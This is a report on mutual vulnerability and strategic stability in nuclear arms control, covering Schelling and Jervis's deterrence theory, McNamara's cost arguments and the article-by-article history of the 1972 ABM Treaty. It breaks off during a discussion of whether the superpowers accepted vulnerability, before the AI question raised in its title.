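# Mutual vulnerability in nuclear arms control, and whether AI offers anything like it

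## What mutual vulnerability means and why limits could rest on it

Mutual vulnerability exists when each of two rivals can do the other unacceptable harm and neither can prevent it. The United States and the Soviet Union were in this position for much of the Cold War, and in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty they agreed to stay almost undefended against each other's missiles. A commentary published by Project Syndicate describes the later treaties, which limited the missiles themselves, as respecting "the fundamental reality of mutual vulnerability". Advocates of limits on military AI now ask whether AI could support a similar bargain. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a 2026 essay on the economist Thomas Schelling, whose ideas underlie much of the theory, examines what the Cold War can teach the United States and China about their new technologies. The answer depends on what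 the nuclear bargain needed to work.

### Deterrence and the two strikes

Deterrence means stopping someone from acting by making them expect to regret it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, a study of nuclear weapons that launch automatically, separate two kinds of threat. A country can threaten denial, meaning that an attack will fail. For example, a country with strong air defences can expect to shoot down most of the bombers sent against it. Or it can threaten punishment, meaning that the attack may well succeed but the attacker will suffer for it. Denial was close to hopeless against long-range nuclear missiles, since a single warhead that got through could wreck a city, so the superpowers relied on punishment.

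A country can retaliate against a nuclear attack only if some of its weapons survive. Strategists therefore distinguish a first strike, an opening nuclear attack meant to disarm the enemy, for example by destroying its bombers on their runways, from a second strike, the retaliation the victim can still launch afterwards, such as from submarines at sea. President Kennedy's 1961 budget message, quoted in U.S. Naval Institute (1964), set the standard that enough American forces had to survive a first strike, get through the enemy's defences and inflict unacceptable losses, and that any would-be attacker had to know it. Forces that meet this standard give a country a secure second strike. The main threat to them is counterforce, which means targeting the enemy's weapons and command systems, such as missile silos, rather than its cities.

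Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the nuclear form of mutual vulnerability, in which whoever strikes first suffers destruction in return. It requires more than large arsenals on both sides, because each side must be able to retaliate after being struck. Schelling (1980) explained the difference in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, using two gunfighters in the Old West. Either man can kill the other, but the one who draws first probably lives, so each has a reason to draw early and knows that the other does too. If both could count on living long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would gain by drawing first.

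Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense for most of the 1960s, defined "unacceptable" destruction as the loss of 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, which American analysts thought 200 one-megaton warheads could achieve. Glaser and Fetter (2016), in *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, point out that these figures mostly marked the point where extra warheads stopped adding much damage, and did not come from any assessment of what Soviet leaders would tolerate. The analysts also counted damage from blast but not from fire. According to later estimates that included fire, only about 70 such warheads could kill a fifth of the Soviet population, and about 40 could kill a fifth of the American one.

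### Two kinds of stability

Crisis stability exists when neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. If two air forces keep all their bombers on open runways, whichever attacks first wins. Both commanders know this, so a flock of geese on a radar screen could start a war that neither government wanted. The political scientist Robert Jervis recounts in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that Schelling and Morton Halperin, in their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*, thought the possible reward for going first was the most "mischievous" feature of the weapons of their day. Putting the same bombs on submarines that nobody can find mostly removes that reward, so a government can wait to see whether the radar is showing geese or bombers.

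Arms-race stability exists when neither side gains by building more in peacetime. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses submarines as an example. One side's submarine missiles are of little use for sinking the other side's submarines. So if the Soviet Union doubled its fleet of missile submarines, the American fleet would be as safe as before, and the United States would have no military need to build more.

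Here, strategic stability means the two together. Carnegie Endowment (2013) credits this two-part definition to Edward Warner, who represented the US Secretary of Defense in the New START arms talks and offered it as the narrowest of three uses. Advocates of strategic stability have never settled on one meaning, but PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) notes that the narrow version closely follows a joint statement issued by the Soviet Union and the United States.

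### Why a defence can look like preparation for attack

One side's missile defenses might look threatening to the other, and some invented numbers help show why. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and one side builds 100 interceptors. Each interceptor gets one shot and hits seven times out of ten, so the system stops 70 warheads.

If the enemy fires everything it has, 930 of its 1,000 warheads land. The defence has achieved next to nothing.

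Now suppose the side with the interceptors strikes first and destroys 90% of the enemy's force. The enemy has 100 warheads left to fire back. The same interceptors stop 70 of them, and 30 land. The defence therefore stops 70% of the warheads fired when its owner strikes first, compared with 7% when the enemy does.

The enemy's planners can make the same calculation. They see a system that helps a country little if it waits to be attacked and a great deal if it attacks first. They cannot know its leaders' intentions, so they have to allow for the worse possibility, and they will probably build more missiles. Glaser and Fetter use the term "damage limitation" for destroying what one can on the ground and then intercepting what survives. Jervis wrote that in the world of deterrence, "offensive weapons are those that provide defense". Interceptors placed around missile silos, however, help the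 retaliatory force survive and do little to shield the population, which is why, as Jervis reports, some arms controllers opposed defending cities and favoured defending missile fields. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, a survey of the field's debates, notes that some scholars doubt governments can tell which of a rival's weapons are stabilising.

Being hit by 30 warheads would still be a catastrophe, so no sane leader would choose it in calm times. The danger is in a crisis, when a leader is convinced that war is coming anyway and the choice seems to be between being hit by 930 warheads or by 30.

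The result also depends heavily on the assumed 90%. Schelling's own calculation gave each missile an even chance of destroying one enemy missile. At those odds, cutting 1,000 separately housed warheads down to 100 takes about 3,400 shots, more than three times what the attacker owns. If the warheads sit ten to a missile, there are only 100 targets, and the same cut takes about 340 shots, roughly a third of the attacker's arsenal. Jervis warned in 1978 that if both sides relied on land-based missiles carrying several warheads each, the old temptation to strike first could return.

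### Fact, knowledge, acceptance

Mutual vulnerability can exist at three levels. It can be a fact, meaning that each side could destroy the other and neither could prevent it. Both sides can know this. And both can accept it by agreeing not to try to escape it.

The difference between being vulnerable and knowing it matters because leaders act on what they believe. Jervis thought the 1950s would have been more dangerous if decision makers had understood how exposed their own bombers and missiles were, since they would have felt more pressure to strike first. Once both sides have a secure second strike, ignorance becomes dangerous, so each government wants its enemy to be certain that it would retaliate. Schelling added that each government also wants its enemy to see that it knows the enemy is certain, so that nobody suspects it of doubting its own deterrent and striking early.

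A government can know that its country is vulnerable without accepting it. American officials know that Chinese missiles can reach American cities, yet Brookings (2019) describes Washington as having "long resisted acknowledging" mutual vulnerability with China. The United States preferred to keep some ability to limit the damage from a nuclear war, which need not mean it planned to start one. Chinese experts distrusted this. Glaser and Fetter quote their complaint that something must be badly wrong if the United States could not answer a question as simple as "do you accept mutual vulnerability or not?"

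A treaty limiting defences needs acceptance, or at least something close to it, because such a treaty is a promise to leave the exit alone. A government that knows it is exposed and hates the fact has every reason to refuse, or else to sign and then spend the money on some other way out that the treaty fails to cover. (Acceptance does not have to be on paper. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay from 1960 that a journal later reprinted, used the pause in nuclear testing of that time as his example: there was no signed agreement, and each side held back only as long as the other did.)

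A government that cannot escape mutual vulnerability may still refuse to accept it, often because of its allies. The United States had promised to defend places like West Berlin, deep inside East Germany, where Soviet-bloc armies vastly outnumbered Western ones. If nuclear war meant suicide for both sides, a threat to start one over Berlin was not very believable. Schelling's own views were mixed. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* recounts that at about the time he and Halperin were writing in favour of mutual vulnerability, he sent Kennedy a memo on the Berlin crisis that treated nuclear strikes as signals in a contest of nerve. Jervis answered the problem of allies by arguing that nobody can be sure where fighting between nuclear powers will stop, and that this risk deters attacks on allies even when a threat of all-out war would not be credible. His argument helps, but an ally might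 reasonably want a firmer guarantee.

### Four conditions

In this report, accepting mutual vulnerability counts as a sensible choice when four conditions hold: each side can do unacceptable harm even after absorbing a first strike, neither has an affordable way to escape that vulnerability, both can see that this is so, and neither gains much from building more weapons. This list is the report's own synthesis of Schelling and Halperin's 1961 book, Jervis's work of 1978 and 1989, and Glaser's writing, none of which sets it out in this form.

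The ability to do harm after being attacked comes first because everything else depends on it. A country whose weapons would not survive an attack has to fire early or risk losing them. An arsenal's value depends on how many weapons would survive, so a large one can be worth less than a small one. In Schelling's example, 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a one-in-ten chance of surviving. Keeping weapons safe also takes work. Albert Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, which strongly influenced Schelling, argued in 1959 that deterrence in the coming decade would be "neither inevitable nor impossible" and would require steady effort.

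A bargain lasts when neither side can afford to escape vulnerability. If one side could buy its way out, it would have a reason to do so as soon as it had the money, and the other side, expecting this, would be foolish to sign. Jervis thought the defender of a retaliatory force could cancel the other side's spending with much smaller sums. Schelling's example, in which each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target, shows how. To leave a defender with only 100 missiles, the attacker needs about 200 shots if the defender starts with 200, about 800 if it starts with 400, and about 2,400 if it starts with 800. So when the defender goes from 400 missiles to 800, the attacker needs about 1,600 more.

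Mutual vulnerability is less certain when one side has a small arsenal. In 2016 China had only about 45 missiles that could reach major American cities, and Glaser and Fetter conceded that limiting the damage from a Chinese attack was "not clearly out of reach". They advised the United States to give up trying, partly because China was deploying mobile missiles that are hard to find. Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Long replied that American prospects in a long arms race were far better than Glaser and Fetter thought. When specialists disagree this much about the same arsenals, the weaker side can hardly assume that the stronger side will stay vulnerable.

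Visibility matters because a government that cannot see its rival's forces has to guess their size, and it will guess high. Schelling imagined two countries that each feel safe as long as the other has less than twice as many missiles. If both can count the other's missiles, they can stop at a modest number, but if neither can, each may feel it has to keep building without limit. Schelling also saw that an inspector who learns how many missiles there are may learn where they are, which is what an attacker needs to know. Missile submarines partly avoid this problem, since a rival can count them in port without knowing where they go afterwards.

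If extra weapons brought real advantages, a limit would mean giving something up every year. Jervis took seriously two ways they might. Other countries might read a smaller arsenal as a sign of weaker will, or an enemy with more missiles might wear down the smaller force in a slow war of limited strikes. He replied that both worries depend largely on belief, and that if American leaders kept insisting that extra missiles were a waste of money, few others would think differently. If he was right, the condition that extra weapons bring no real advantage can fail because people stop believing it, even if the weapons don't change.

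### What a state gives up by signing

Suppose all four conditions hold, and two rivals agree to cap their warheads at 1,000 each and build no interceptors. Each has given up interceptors that would not have saved its cities and warheads that would have added little to the damage it could do. The usual worry about arms treaties is cheating, so suppose one side secretly builds 300 extra warheads. If the other side has 500 at sea where nobody can find them, the extra warheads don't threaten those 500. That side has time to check the evidence, complain, and start building again if it has to.

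Jervis made the general version of this argument with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both do better by cooperating, but each does best by cheating while the other cooperates. He argued that rival states arm mostly because they fear being the one that cooperates alone. If cooperating alone would do a state less harm, it can wait to see what the other does. The best situation is one where cheating can do little harm and a complete breakdown would hurt everyone, which is roughly the situation of two countries with secure second strikes. This depends little on trust, and Schelling even thought that pretending to trust each other might stop the two sides from seeing their common interest clearly.

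He also thought the cap should not be too low. If each side had few missiles, a country with two or three times as many as its rival might be able to strike first and escape serious retaliation, whereas at higher numbers it might need ten times as many. Deep cuts could therefore make cheating more tempting, which is a problem for anyone who sees a limit as the first step towards abolition.

*The Purposes of Arms Control* records the opposite objection, that if nuclear weapons already make war between great powers pointless, fine-tuning the arsenals by treaty may not matter much. This is partly right, since a limit that is easy to accept because little depends on it may also achieve little. But the conditions that make war pointless do not persist automatically. Missiles become more accurate, and Schelling warned in 1960 that a satellite both sides welcomed as a source of warning could turn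 out a year later to be an aid to surprise attack. A ban on interceptors helps keep escape from vulnerability unaffordable, which is one of the conditions the ban depends on. A government that signs away interceptors while they work badly gives up very little, but if they improve, it gives up more each year under the same treaty.

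## Why the superpowers limited missile defence, 1961 to 1974

In a 1961 test, the Soviet Union became the first country to shoot down a ballistic missile in flight, and it soon began building a missile defence around Moscow. American commanders wanted one too. McNamara reported in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* that the heads of the Army and the Navy considered the lack of a missile defence "the most glaring present deficiency" in the country's military posture. In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty giving up nearly all such defences. To reach that agreement, officials on both sides had to abandon the seemingly obvious idea that a country should defend itself if it can.

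### What each side was building

The Soviet system around Moscow was the A-35, which the Americans called Galosh. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara expected 16 to 32 of its launchers to be working by 1967 or 1968. American intelligence worried more about a second network, known as Tallinn, near Leningrad and across the European part of the country, because analysts couldn't tell whether it was for shooting down missiles, bombers or both. According to the US government's Office of the Historian, the Joint Chiefs of Staff cited Tallinn as proof of hostile intent and a reason to build an American system. Analysts later decided that it was weak and no threat to American retaliation.

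The Chiefs favoured Nike-X, which combined long-range interceptors to stop warheads high above the country with short-range ones, called Sprint, to stop any that got through as they neared their targets. A "thin" version would have protected 15 or 25 cities and a "thick" one 25 or 50, and officials expected people everywhere else to demand the same protection.

### McNamara's yardstick

McNamara's test was assured destruction, which required American retaliation to be able to kill 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* quotes two of his former analysts, who called this threshold a "judgment reached by the Secretary of Defense" that the president and Congress accepted. They calculated that 100 one-megaton warheads would kill about 37 million people, or 15 percent of the population, and destroy 59 percent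 of industry. Doubling the number to 200 would raise the figures only to 21 and 72 percent.

The percentages were not fixed. Arms Control Wonk (2011), a blog by nuclear specialists, notes that McNamara first wanted the ability to destroy 25 to 30 percent of the population and two-thirds of industry. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* calls the assumptions arbitrary and reports that he wanted a ceiling on the size of the force. That is plausible, since the Air Force wanted at least 2,400 Minuteman missiles, the main American land-based type, and he settled on 1,000.

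Although the required level of damage was arbitrary, it meant that if Soviet interceptors could stop some American warheads, the United States had to add enough to still inflict it. McNamara's department also assumed that Soviet planners had the same two goals as American ones, according to a paper in the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents. If so, they would also add warheads in response to American interceptors.

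### Why adding a warhead was cheaper than stopping one

In his memorandum to Johnson, McNamara estimated that a hypothetical, very heavy Soviet defence, with 2,475 long-range and 1,800 short-range interceptors by the 1972 budget year, would cost Moscow the equivalent of $25 billion over five years. To keep its ability to retaliate, the United States would need to put new Poseidon missiles into 31 existing submarines, for $3.2 billion over the same period, and equip its Minuteman missiles with "penetration aids", devices such as decoys that confuse a defence, for about $214 million. The American response would therefore cost roughly a seventh as much as the Soviet defence. This comparison slightly understates the attacker's costs, because the United States already owned the submarines, but the gap is large enough to leave room for error.

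Much of the saving came from a new technology, multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. The defender then needed one successful interception per warhead instead of one per missile. American submarines of the time carried 16 missiles each. With ten warheads on every missile, a single submarine could send 160 warheads at a city, and a defence with 100 interceptors would run out even if every shot hit.

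MIRVs also made a first strike more tempting, because a weapon designed to get past a defence could destroy missiles in their silos too. In McNamara's worst case, which he thought unlikely, the Soviet Union would put six large, accurate warheads on each of 150 heavy missiles, giving it 900 to use against 1,000 American silos.

Nobody in the government thought Nike-X could stop an all-out Soviet attack, but the Chiefs argued that saving some lives and protecting some American missiles was worth the money. They based their estimate of lives saved on the missiles the Soviet Union already had. McNamara expected Moscow to build more missiles to overcome the defence, which would then save almost no one.

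McNamara had good reason to expect the Soviet Union to respond to new American interceptors, because its planners might already doubt their ability to retaliate. By his own estimate, a cautious Soviet planner could conclude that after an American first strike, the surviving Soviet missiles would kill less than 10 percent of Americans. That calculation assumed that the Soviet Union spent its money on heavy missiles and interceptors, and left its missiles as exposed as they were.

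A writer for the U.S. Naval Institute (1967) objected that the policy relied on a "historically deceitful enemy" to act rationally, and wanted to stop giving enemy missiles a "free ride". The objection has merit, because deterrence depends on the other side being rational, whereas interceptors that work do not. But the interceptors available at the time would not have worked well enough to remove that dependence.

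### Kosygin's case for defence

The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, knew the cost argument and found it repellent. When British ministers raised missile defence with him in London in February 1967, he asked what sort of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way", according to an American official's notes from the British record (National Security Archive, 1967). He said any child knew that offensive weapons were easier to buy, and he fully understood that one side's defences would lead the other to build more missiles. But he argued that nuclear war would be "neutralized" if every country perfected its defences, and that governments that scrapped defences would spend the savings on offensive weapons.

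Kosygin argued that a country was plainly concerned with defending itself if it built defences without building up its offensive weapons. The Soviet Union failed this test. McNamara's memorandum estimated that Soviet long-range land-based missile launchers would rise from between 310 and 364 in 1966 to at least 600 in 1968. Kosygin's point about where the savings would go holds up much better, and it shaped the eventual bargain.

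President Johnson met Kosygin that June at a college in Glassboro, New Jersey, and had McNamara argue over lunch for limiting defences. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) describes the summit as the first time the United States had put this argument to Soviet leaders. According to the summary in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, Kosygin replied that offensive weapons were the root of the trouble and accused the Americans of a "commercial approach". That afternoon he was still "shocked" by an earlier speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper. His argument was in the spirit of the Soviet idea of those years that "Defense is moral and offense is immoral", as Nazarkin (2021), a later Soviet negotiator, puts it in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, though the word "moral" does not appear in Read's summary.

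The two sides were closer than the mood suggested. Kosygin said he would agree if the talks covered offensive and defensive weapons together, and McNamara answered that this was what he had meant. But Kosygin also wanted the wars in Vietnam and the Middle East dealt with first, and he refused to set a date. The lunch also broke up before McNamara finished. In August, according to another National Security Archive (1967) document, a Soviet diplomat told an American that it had been a mistake to have McNamara speak in front of so many people, and that he was far more convincing in private.

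### A speech against defence that announced one

McNamara made the argument publicly in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. He said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and that 400 of them would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry (McNamara, 1967, *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara*).

He then said that each side's forces kept growing because a build-up by one would set off a reaction by the other, whatever either government intended. In a passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2014), he said: "It is precisely this action-reaction phenomenon that fuels an arms race." He argued that if the United States put a heavy missile defence across the country, the Soviet Union would add enough missiles to cancel it out. After making this argument, he announced that the United States would build a missile defence.

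McNamara explained that this system was meant for China, according to the transcript in the University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967). The distinction makes some sense. The cost argument applies to a rival that can afford to add warheads, and China did not yet have a single long-range missile and could not have outbuilt even a thin American system for years. The system would cost about $5 billion. According to the LBJ Presidential Library (2025), the administration later named it Sentinel and, in the same announcement, assured the public that the country could absorb any attack and still strike back, with or without warning.

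The case for Sentinel was weak. McNamara himself said there were only "marginal grounds" for it, and *The Wrong Race* (1967), a newspaper editorial, repeated his warning that people would press to expand it into a heavy system against the Soviet Union. Officials generally agreed that a Chinese attack on the United States would be suicidal, so ordinary deterrence should have been enough. Time's *The ABM* (1969) attributed the decision at least as much to domestic politics, and repeated the joke that Sentinel was a defence against American Republicans. In Time's *The Missing Card*, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, a think tank close to the Air Force, gave another reason for building it, which was that Washington needed something to bargain with.

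The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) calls the theory of action and reaction "an enduring theme" in criticism of American nuclear programmes. The evidence from the 1960s is mixed. MIRVs and penetration aids fit the theory well, since McNamara justified them as an answer to Soviet interceptors. The "missile gap" fits too. *NAC ABM Briefing* (1967), an American briefing for its NATO allies, pointed out that exaggerated Soviet claims about missiles had mainly caused an American build-up that left Moscow worse off. But a country that is far behind has its own reasons to build, whatever its rival does. In 1965, as Time recalled, American officials concluded that the Soviet Union had given up competing on numbers, and it then raced ahead.

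### The American programme shrinks

By 1969 Sentinel had become unpopular. In February Hubert Humphrey, Johnson's former vice president, opposed it in a speech, warning that it would upset the nuclear balance (*Humphrey Opposes Deployment of Sentinel Anti-Ballistic Missile System*, Minnesota Historical Society, 1969). That spring President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, a 12-site plan to protect Minuteman missiles and stop accidental launches and a small Chinese attack.

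*The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001), an annotated collection of declassified documents, describes what happened next. Defending missiles was less provocative than defending cities, but some of Safeguard's later sites were to defend cities and industry, so a Soviet planner had grounds for seeing it as the start of a larger system. Former officials, including Dean Acheson and Paul Nitze, lobbied Congress for Safeguard. In August 1969 the Senate split evenly, and the vice president's vote saved the programme.

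Congress paid for two sites, at Grand Forks in North Dakota and Malmstrom in Montana, and showed little interest in more. In January 1971 two members of the White House staff told Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that a four-site Safeguard would save only about ten more Minuteman missiles than no defence against the worst threat expected by 1979. They still wanted to keep Safeguard as a bargaining chip.

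### What changed minds in Moscow

The fullest Soviet account comes from Roland Timerbaev, then a young diplomat in the Foreign Ministry. Timerbaev (2023) describes the leadership's view that defence was good and offence evil as "naively simple". His superior, Kirill Novikov, thought that nobody could build a defence that covered the country, and that trying would only provoke the Americans into adding missiles. From early 1964 American officials had been proposing to Soviet diplomats and scientists that both sides give up missile defences. Novikov had Timerbaev collect these proposals until there were enough to show the minister, Andrei Gromyko, who saw the point at once and asked the party leadership to order a review.

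The academician Aleksandr Shchukin, one of the chief promoters of the Soviet missile defence system, then summoned Timerbaev to the Kremlin several times and asked him, somewhat sarcastically, how anyone could forbid defence. In March 1966 the leadership nevertheless told its ambassador in Washington to sound out the Americans on limits, provided they covered offensive weapons too. By the time Kosygin denounced the idea in London and at Glassboro, his government had been quietly exploring it for about a year.

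Timerbaev was describing his own ministry's victory some forty years later, and he may have given it too much credit, because other factors also favoured limiting missile defence. MIRVs had made the Moscow system easy to overwhelm. The CIA concluded in August 1970 that the Soviet Union had cut back its plans for Moscow, probably because it recognised that a determined attacker could swamp the defence or exhaust its interceptors. The balance of forces had also changed. In 1967 the Soviet Union was ahead in missile defence and behind in missiles, so a limit on defence alone would have restricted its lead and left the American one untouched. By late 1969 it had built many more missiles, and it faced Safeguard, an American defence programme that its negotiators plainly worried about.

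None of these explains the change alone, but together they left few reasons to keep resisting it. In July 1968 the two governments announced that they would negotiate on both kinds of weapon. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the negotiations, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969.

### How the number of sites came about

In April 1970 the Americans proposed that each side defend only its capital. Burr thinks Nixon and Kissinger probably expected Moscow to refuse, which would have helped them get money for Safeguard. Moscow showed interest at once, and confirmed that August that it favoured the idea. Washington had now offered to defend a city that Congress did not want to defend and to give up the missile sites that Congress was paying for. Kissinger told a colleague that he couldn't understand how it had happened.

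The Americans tried to recover by proposing four missile defence sites for themselves and one, at Moscow, for the Soviets. The Soviet delegation thought this absurd, and the Americans then proposed three sites to one, and later two to one. In April 1972, on a flight back from a ski trip in Lapland, the American delegate Raymond Garthoff and two Soviet counterparts sketched a solution in which each side would have one site to defend its capital and one to defend a missile field. Within days the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, read it aloud to Kissinger as a Soviet offer.

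That arrangement did not come from a theory of stability. According to *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), Kissinger's staff expected critics to say that it left the United States with a "worthless" missile-field defence and a "useless" one for Washington. But ineffective defences suited anyone who wanted both sides to remain vulnerable.

### The treaty, article by article

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972 (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, 1972). Most of its articles block a particular way for one side to escape the other's retaliation.

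In Article I each side promised not to defend its national territory against missiles, and not to "provide a base" for doing so. This ruled out both a nationwide shield and a partly built one that a government could finish quickly after leaving the treaty. The Soviet side proposed the ban, and Shchukin presented the idea in November 1971. About five years earlier, he had been asking how anyone could forbid defence.

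Article II defines an ABM system by its purpose, countering long-range missiles in flight, and describes it as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Garthoff suggested the word "currently". Without it, a government could have built a laser defence and argued that the treaty covered only the older equipment. The Soviet delegation had resisted an article on future systems because it seemed odd to prohibit something unknown. As a compromise, both sides agreed in a separate statement to discuss limits on any system "based on other physical principles" before anyone deployed one.

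Article III allowed each side two missile defence sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. Each site had to fit within a circle of 150 kilometres' radius and could have no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors. An agreed statement kept the two sites at least 1,300 kilometres apart, so that they could not combine into a regional defence. A hundred perfect interceptors would have made little difference against the 2,200 weapons that American forces had on alert in 1967, some of them on bombers.

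The same article limits radars. Around its capital each side could have six radar complexes, none more than three kilometres across. At the missile field it could have two large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can track many objects at once, and 18 smaller ones. Negotiators argued over radars for months because large radars take years to build and are hard to hide, while interceptors are small and a country can build them quickly, perhaps in secret. A country with radars across its territory would have done most of the work of building a national defence.

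Article IV allowed each side 15 launchers at its test ranges, to keep a range from becoming another defended area. Article V barred both sides from developing, testing or deploying ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Such systems could have moved where they were needed or reached places a fixed site could not, and the limit of two sites would have meant little. The Joint Chiefs opposed restrictions on future systems, and Nixon had to settle the American position with a directive. Article V also banned launchers that fired several interceptors at once or reloaded quickly, and a further statement banned interceptors with more than one independently guided warhead. The warhead ban kept the defender from adding warheads as cheaply as MIRVs had allowed the attacker to.

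Article VI was meant to stop either side from disguising a missile defence as something else. Neither side could give its anti-aircraft missiles the ability to stop long-range missiles, or test them for it, which had been the worry about Tallinn. New early-warning radars had to stand at the edge of the country and face outward, where they could warn of an attack but would be of little help in defending cities further inland.

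Article VII let each side modernise the systems the treaty allowed, and Article VIII required it to dismantle the rest. Article IX barred both sides from giving ABM systems to other states or deploying them abroad, even on an ally's territory. Article X prohibited promises to other countries that conflicted with the treaty. In Article XI, both sides agreed to keep negotiating about offensive weapons.

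Either side could still try to evade the ABM Treaty's limits by building in secret. Under Article XII, each would check the other with "national technical means", which in practice meant mainly satellites. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. This avoided the need for inspectors on the ground, and it suited missile defence because radars and launch sites are big enough to photograph. Article XIII set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments could raise suspicions before they became accusations. Article XIV provided for amendments and a review every five years.

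The treaty had no end date, but Article XV let either side leave with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests", and required it to say what those events were. A nationwide defence would take years to build, so even with such short notice the other side would have time to respond with more missiles, much as McNamara had described. The United States used the clause to leave in 2002.

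Neither side wanted both of the sites the treaty allowed. Congress would not pay to defend Washington, and the Soviet Union had no interest in defending a missile field. In July 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed a protocol limiting each country to one site. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow and the United States kept its site at Grand Forks. Each could switch once between defending its capital and defending a missile field, but only in a year when the treaty was due for review. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the American site has been inactive since 1976.

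### The agreement on offensive missiles

On the same day in 1972 the two leaders signed an Interim Agreement that froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. It could take effect only once both governments had accepted the ABM Treaty. The agreements were linked because limiting only one kind of weapon looks risky. If a country caps its missiles while its rival keeps adding interceptors, its ability to retaliate shrinks every year. If both give up interceptors while one keeps adding accurate missiles, the other's missiles may be destroyed on the ground. In 1967 Kosygin had insisted on limiting both, but by 1971 Moscow wanted to begin with defences alone, while Washington insisted on some limit on offensive weapons too.

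The Interim Agreement was much weaker than the ABM Treaty. Kissinger had carelessly let the Soviet ambassador leave submarine missiles out of the freeze, and he accepted a ceiling of 62 Soviet submarines with 950 launchers to get them back in. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, warned that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty if a fuller agreement on offensive weapons did not follow within five years. No such agreement followed in that time, but the United States stayed in the treaty.

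The larger gap was that the agreement limited launchers but not warheads, so both sides could and did go on replacing single warheads with MIRVs. This counts against the simple version of McNamara's theory. If MIRVs had only been a reaction to Soviet interceptors, an agreement giving up interceptors should have ended the American programme. McNamara had allowed for this in San Francisco, though, when he spoke of "a kind of mad momentum" behind any new nuclear weapon that works. Kosygin's prediction in London that money saved on defence would go into attack also looks fairly accurate.

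### Did the treaty codify mutual assured destruction?

The two governments did not write the doctrine of mutual vulnerability into the ABM Treaty. The preamble begins from the premise that nuclear war would have "devastating consequences for all mankind", then says that limiting defences would help curb the race in offensive arms and reduce the risk of nuclear war. This is nearly the same action-reaction argument that McNamara had made. The words "deterrence", "retaliation" and "vulnerability" appear nowhere in the treaty, and "destruction" appears only in reference to the disposal of surplus ABM equipment.

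The ABM Treaty does not mention mutual deterrence or use the term "mutual assured destruction", which Time was already printing in 1969. Its preamble instead declares an intention to work towards "general and complete disarmament". According to a record in the National Security Archive, the American scientist Paul Doty had dismissed that goal in 1967 as no help in dealing with the arms race, and had called mutual deterrence an unpleasant code to live by, but one that had worked.

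*Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, a commentary on the treaty's provisions, notes that under the treaty each country left the other's retaliatory missiles "unchallenged", which is accurate for missiles in flight. Smith thought the Soviet proposal for Article I was evidence that Moscow accepted "the theory of mutual deterrence". It could also be true, as his own delegation suggested, that Moscow offered a broad promise to avoid the detailed American limits on radars and future systems.

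The two sides also gave up less than the phrase implies. The treaty did not restrict the other ways to limit damage in a nuclear war that McNamara's memorandum had listed: shooting down bombers, sheltering the population from fallout, and destroying the enemy's missiles before launch.

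## Did either side accept vulnerability? 1972 to 2026

When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, they agreed to leave most of their cities open to missile attack. Scholars disagree about why. If the two governments had accepted being vulnerable, other rivals who want to limit a weapon may have to do the same first. If each was only looking for an advantage, rivals may be able to agree on a limit without accepting vulnerability.

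### Three accounts of the bargain

Many supporters of arms control believe that both sides accepted mutual assured destruction and that later limits rested on it. Jervis developed this view most fully in his 1989 book *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution*, where he wrote that "MAD is a fact, not a policy", meaning that it held whatever leaders planned to do with their weapons. From this he predicted peace between the superpowers, few crises, and little connection between the size of a country's arsenal and what its government could gain from it. Gavin introduced four scholars' reassessments of the book in *Book Review Roundtable: The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution 30 Years Later*. One of them, Lawrence Freedman, thinks that the Soviet Union came to accept McNamara's case against defences in the 1970s and treated vulnerability as permanent.

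Some Soviet evidence supports Freedman. *Negotiating Primacy* (Cameron 2025), an archival history of the later arms talks, reports that a Soviet scientific committee had decided by October 1967 that a national missile defence was technically impossible. Yuri Mozzhorin, who ran a leading missile research institute, recalled telling Brezhnev that only a guaranteed retaliatory strike would deter an attack. He won the argument, and from 1974 the Soviet Union put its new missiles in much stronger silos, as a government would if it expected to remain vulnerable and wanted to be sure it could retaliate.

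Brendan Green, in his 2020 book *The Revolution that Failed*, argues that the superpowers never stopped competing. He defended the book in a *Book Review Roundtable* that Mahnken introduced. If both governments had believed in MAD, Green says, they would have seen extra weapons as a waste of money and found it easy to agree on limits. Instead they raced. He gives three reasons why sensible leaders might do so:

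- It is often unclear who is defending the status quo, as it was in Berlin, so both sides in a crisis may expect the other to back down.
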